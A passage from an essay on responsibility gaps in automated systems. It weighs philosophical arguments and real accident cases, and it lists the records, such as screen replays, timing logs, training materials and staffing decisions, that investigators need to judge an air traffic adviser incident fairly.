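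Fixing one gap can leave the others open. Minab's families could receive money from a compensation fund without learning what happened, and the Pentagon could still publish nothing even if the system were perfectly explainable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore wanted designers to aim for meaningful human control over people, institutions and technology together. An organisation that cannot achieve all of this can still use the four gaps to identify which one it has.

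#### Whether the gap is overstated

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) goes further and denies that the gap exists. Tigard argues that holding somebody responsible includes demanding an explanation, compensation or a change in behaviour, as well as blaming a person who had full knowledge and control. People can still make those demands after an accident with a learning machine. Peter Königs (2022) asks why a gap would matter even if it existed. If machines caused less harm overall and victims received compensation, it is not obvious what would be lost when nobody was to blame.

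Königs's question has a fairly good answer in the Minab case. Victims' families often want to know what happened and to hear somebody admit it, which money does not give them. But this supports a demand for openness more than it supports Matthias's argument. In all four cases, people made choices that mattered, such as writing the braking delay, removing the second crew member or cutting the review team. The difficulty was finding out what they had decided and then getting a court or ministry to take it into account.

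### The records a fair finding needs

Accident investigations depend on recorded data. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla said it did not have key data from the Florida crash, but an expert hired by the victims' side recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data. Without that expert, the jury would have seen less of what the car had detected.

Monitoring logs are not enough for this purpose, because an investigator has to reconstruct a few minutes of one shift. For the air traffic adviser, the employer would need these records:

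| Subject | What to keep | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What was displayed | A replay of the actual screen and its sounds, including anything that covered the proposal | Whether the controller could have noticed the error |
| For how long | Times of the alert, proposal, acceptance and radio call, on the same clock as the radar | Whether there was time for a proper check |
| Who could override | Who was on duty, what each could change or stop, and how many other alerts were open | Whether the authority to reject was usable |
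| What training said | The course materials, manuals and briefings in force, and the date of each controller's last practice | What the controller could reasonably expect of the adviser |
| What the system was | Software version, settings, input data and known faults | Whether the developer contributed |
| Who set the conditions | Rosters, test results, staff warnings and the signatures that approved them | Whether the employer contributed |

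A difference between what the software sent and what the screen showed can reverse a finding. Suppose the adviser's log records a proposal 120 seconds before the aircraft lost separation. The controller needed 90 seconds to handle the proposal and, according to the log, had exactly 90 before the aircraft had to turn. But the screen replay shows that a weather window covered the proposal for the first 12 seconds. That left the controller only 78 seconds, so the fault lies with whoever allowed the weather window to cover the proposal.

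The training records should include informal messages as well as the official manual. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users of tools such as Maven often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. If a supervisor has told new controllers for months that the adviser "checks the clearances", that statement helps explain why a controller accepted a bad turn more than a manual no one has opened since the training course.

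The system should save all these records automatically after any loss of separation, before routine deletion removes them. A copy should go to someone who works for neither the employer nor the developer, since either may benefit from missing evidence. The controller or their representative should have access to the same copy.

Employers also tend to record operators much more thoroughly than managers. Uber's camera recorded where the driver was looking almost second by second, but it could not record the decision to put one person in the car instead of two. When managers meet and decide to cut a control room's roster, the employer should therefore keep the minutes for at least as long as it keeps recordings of the controllers' voices.
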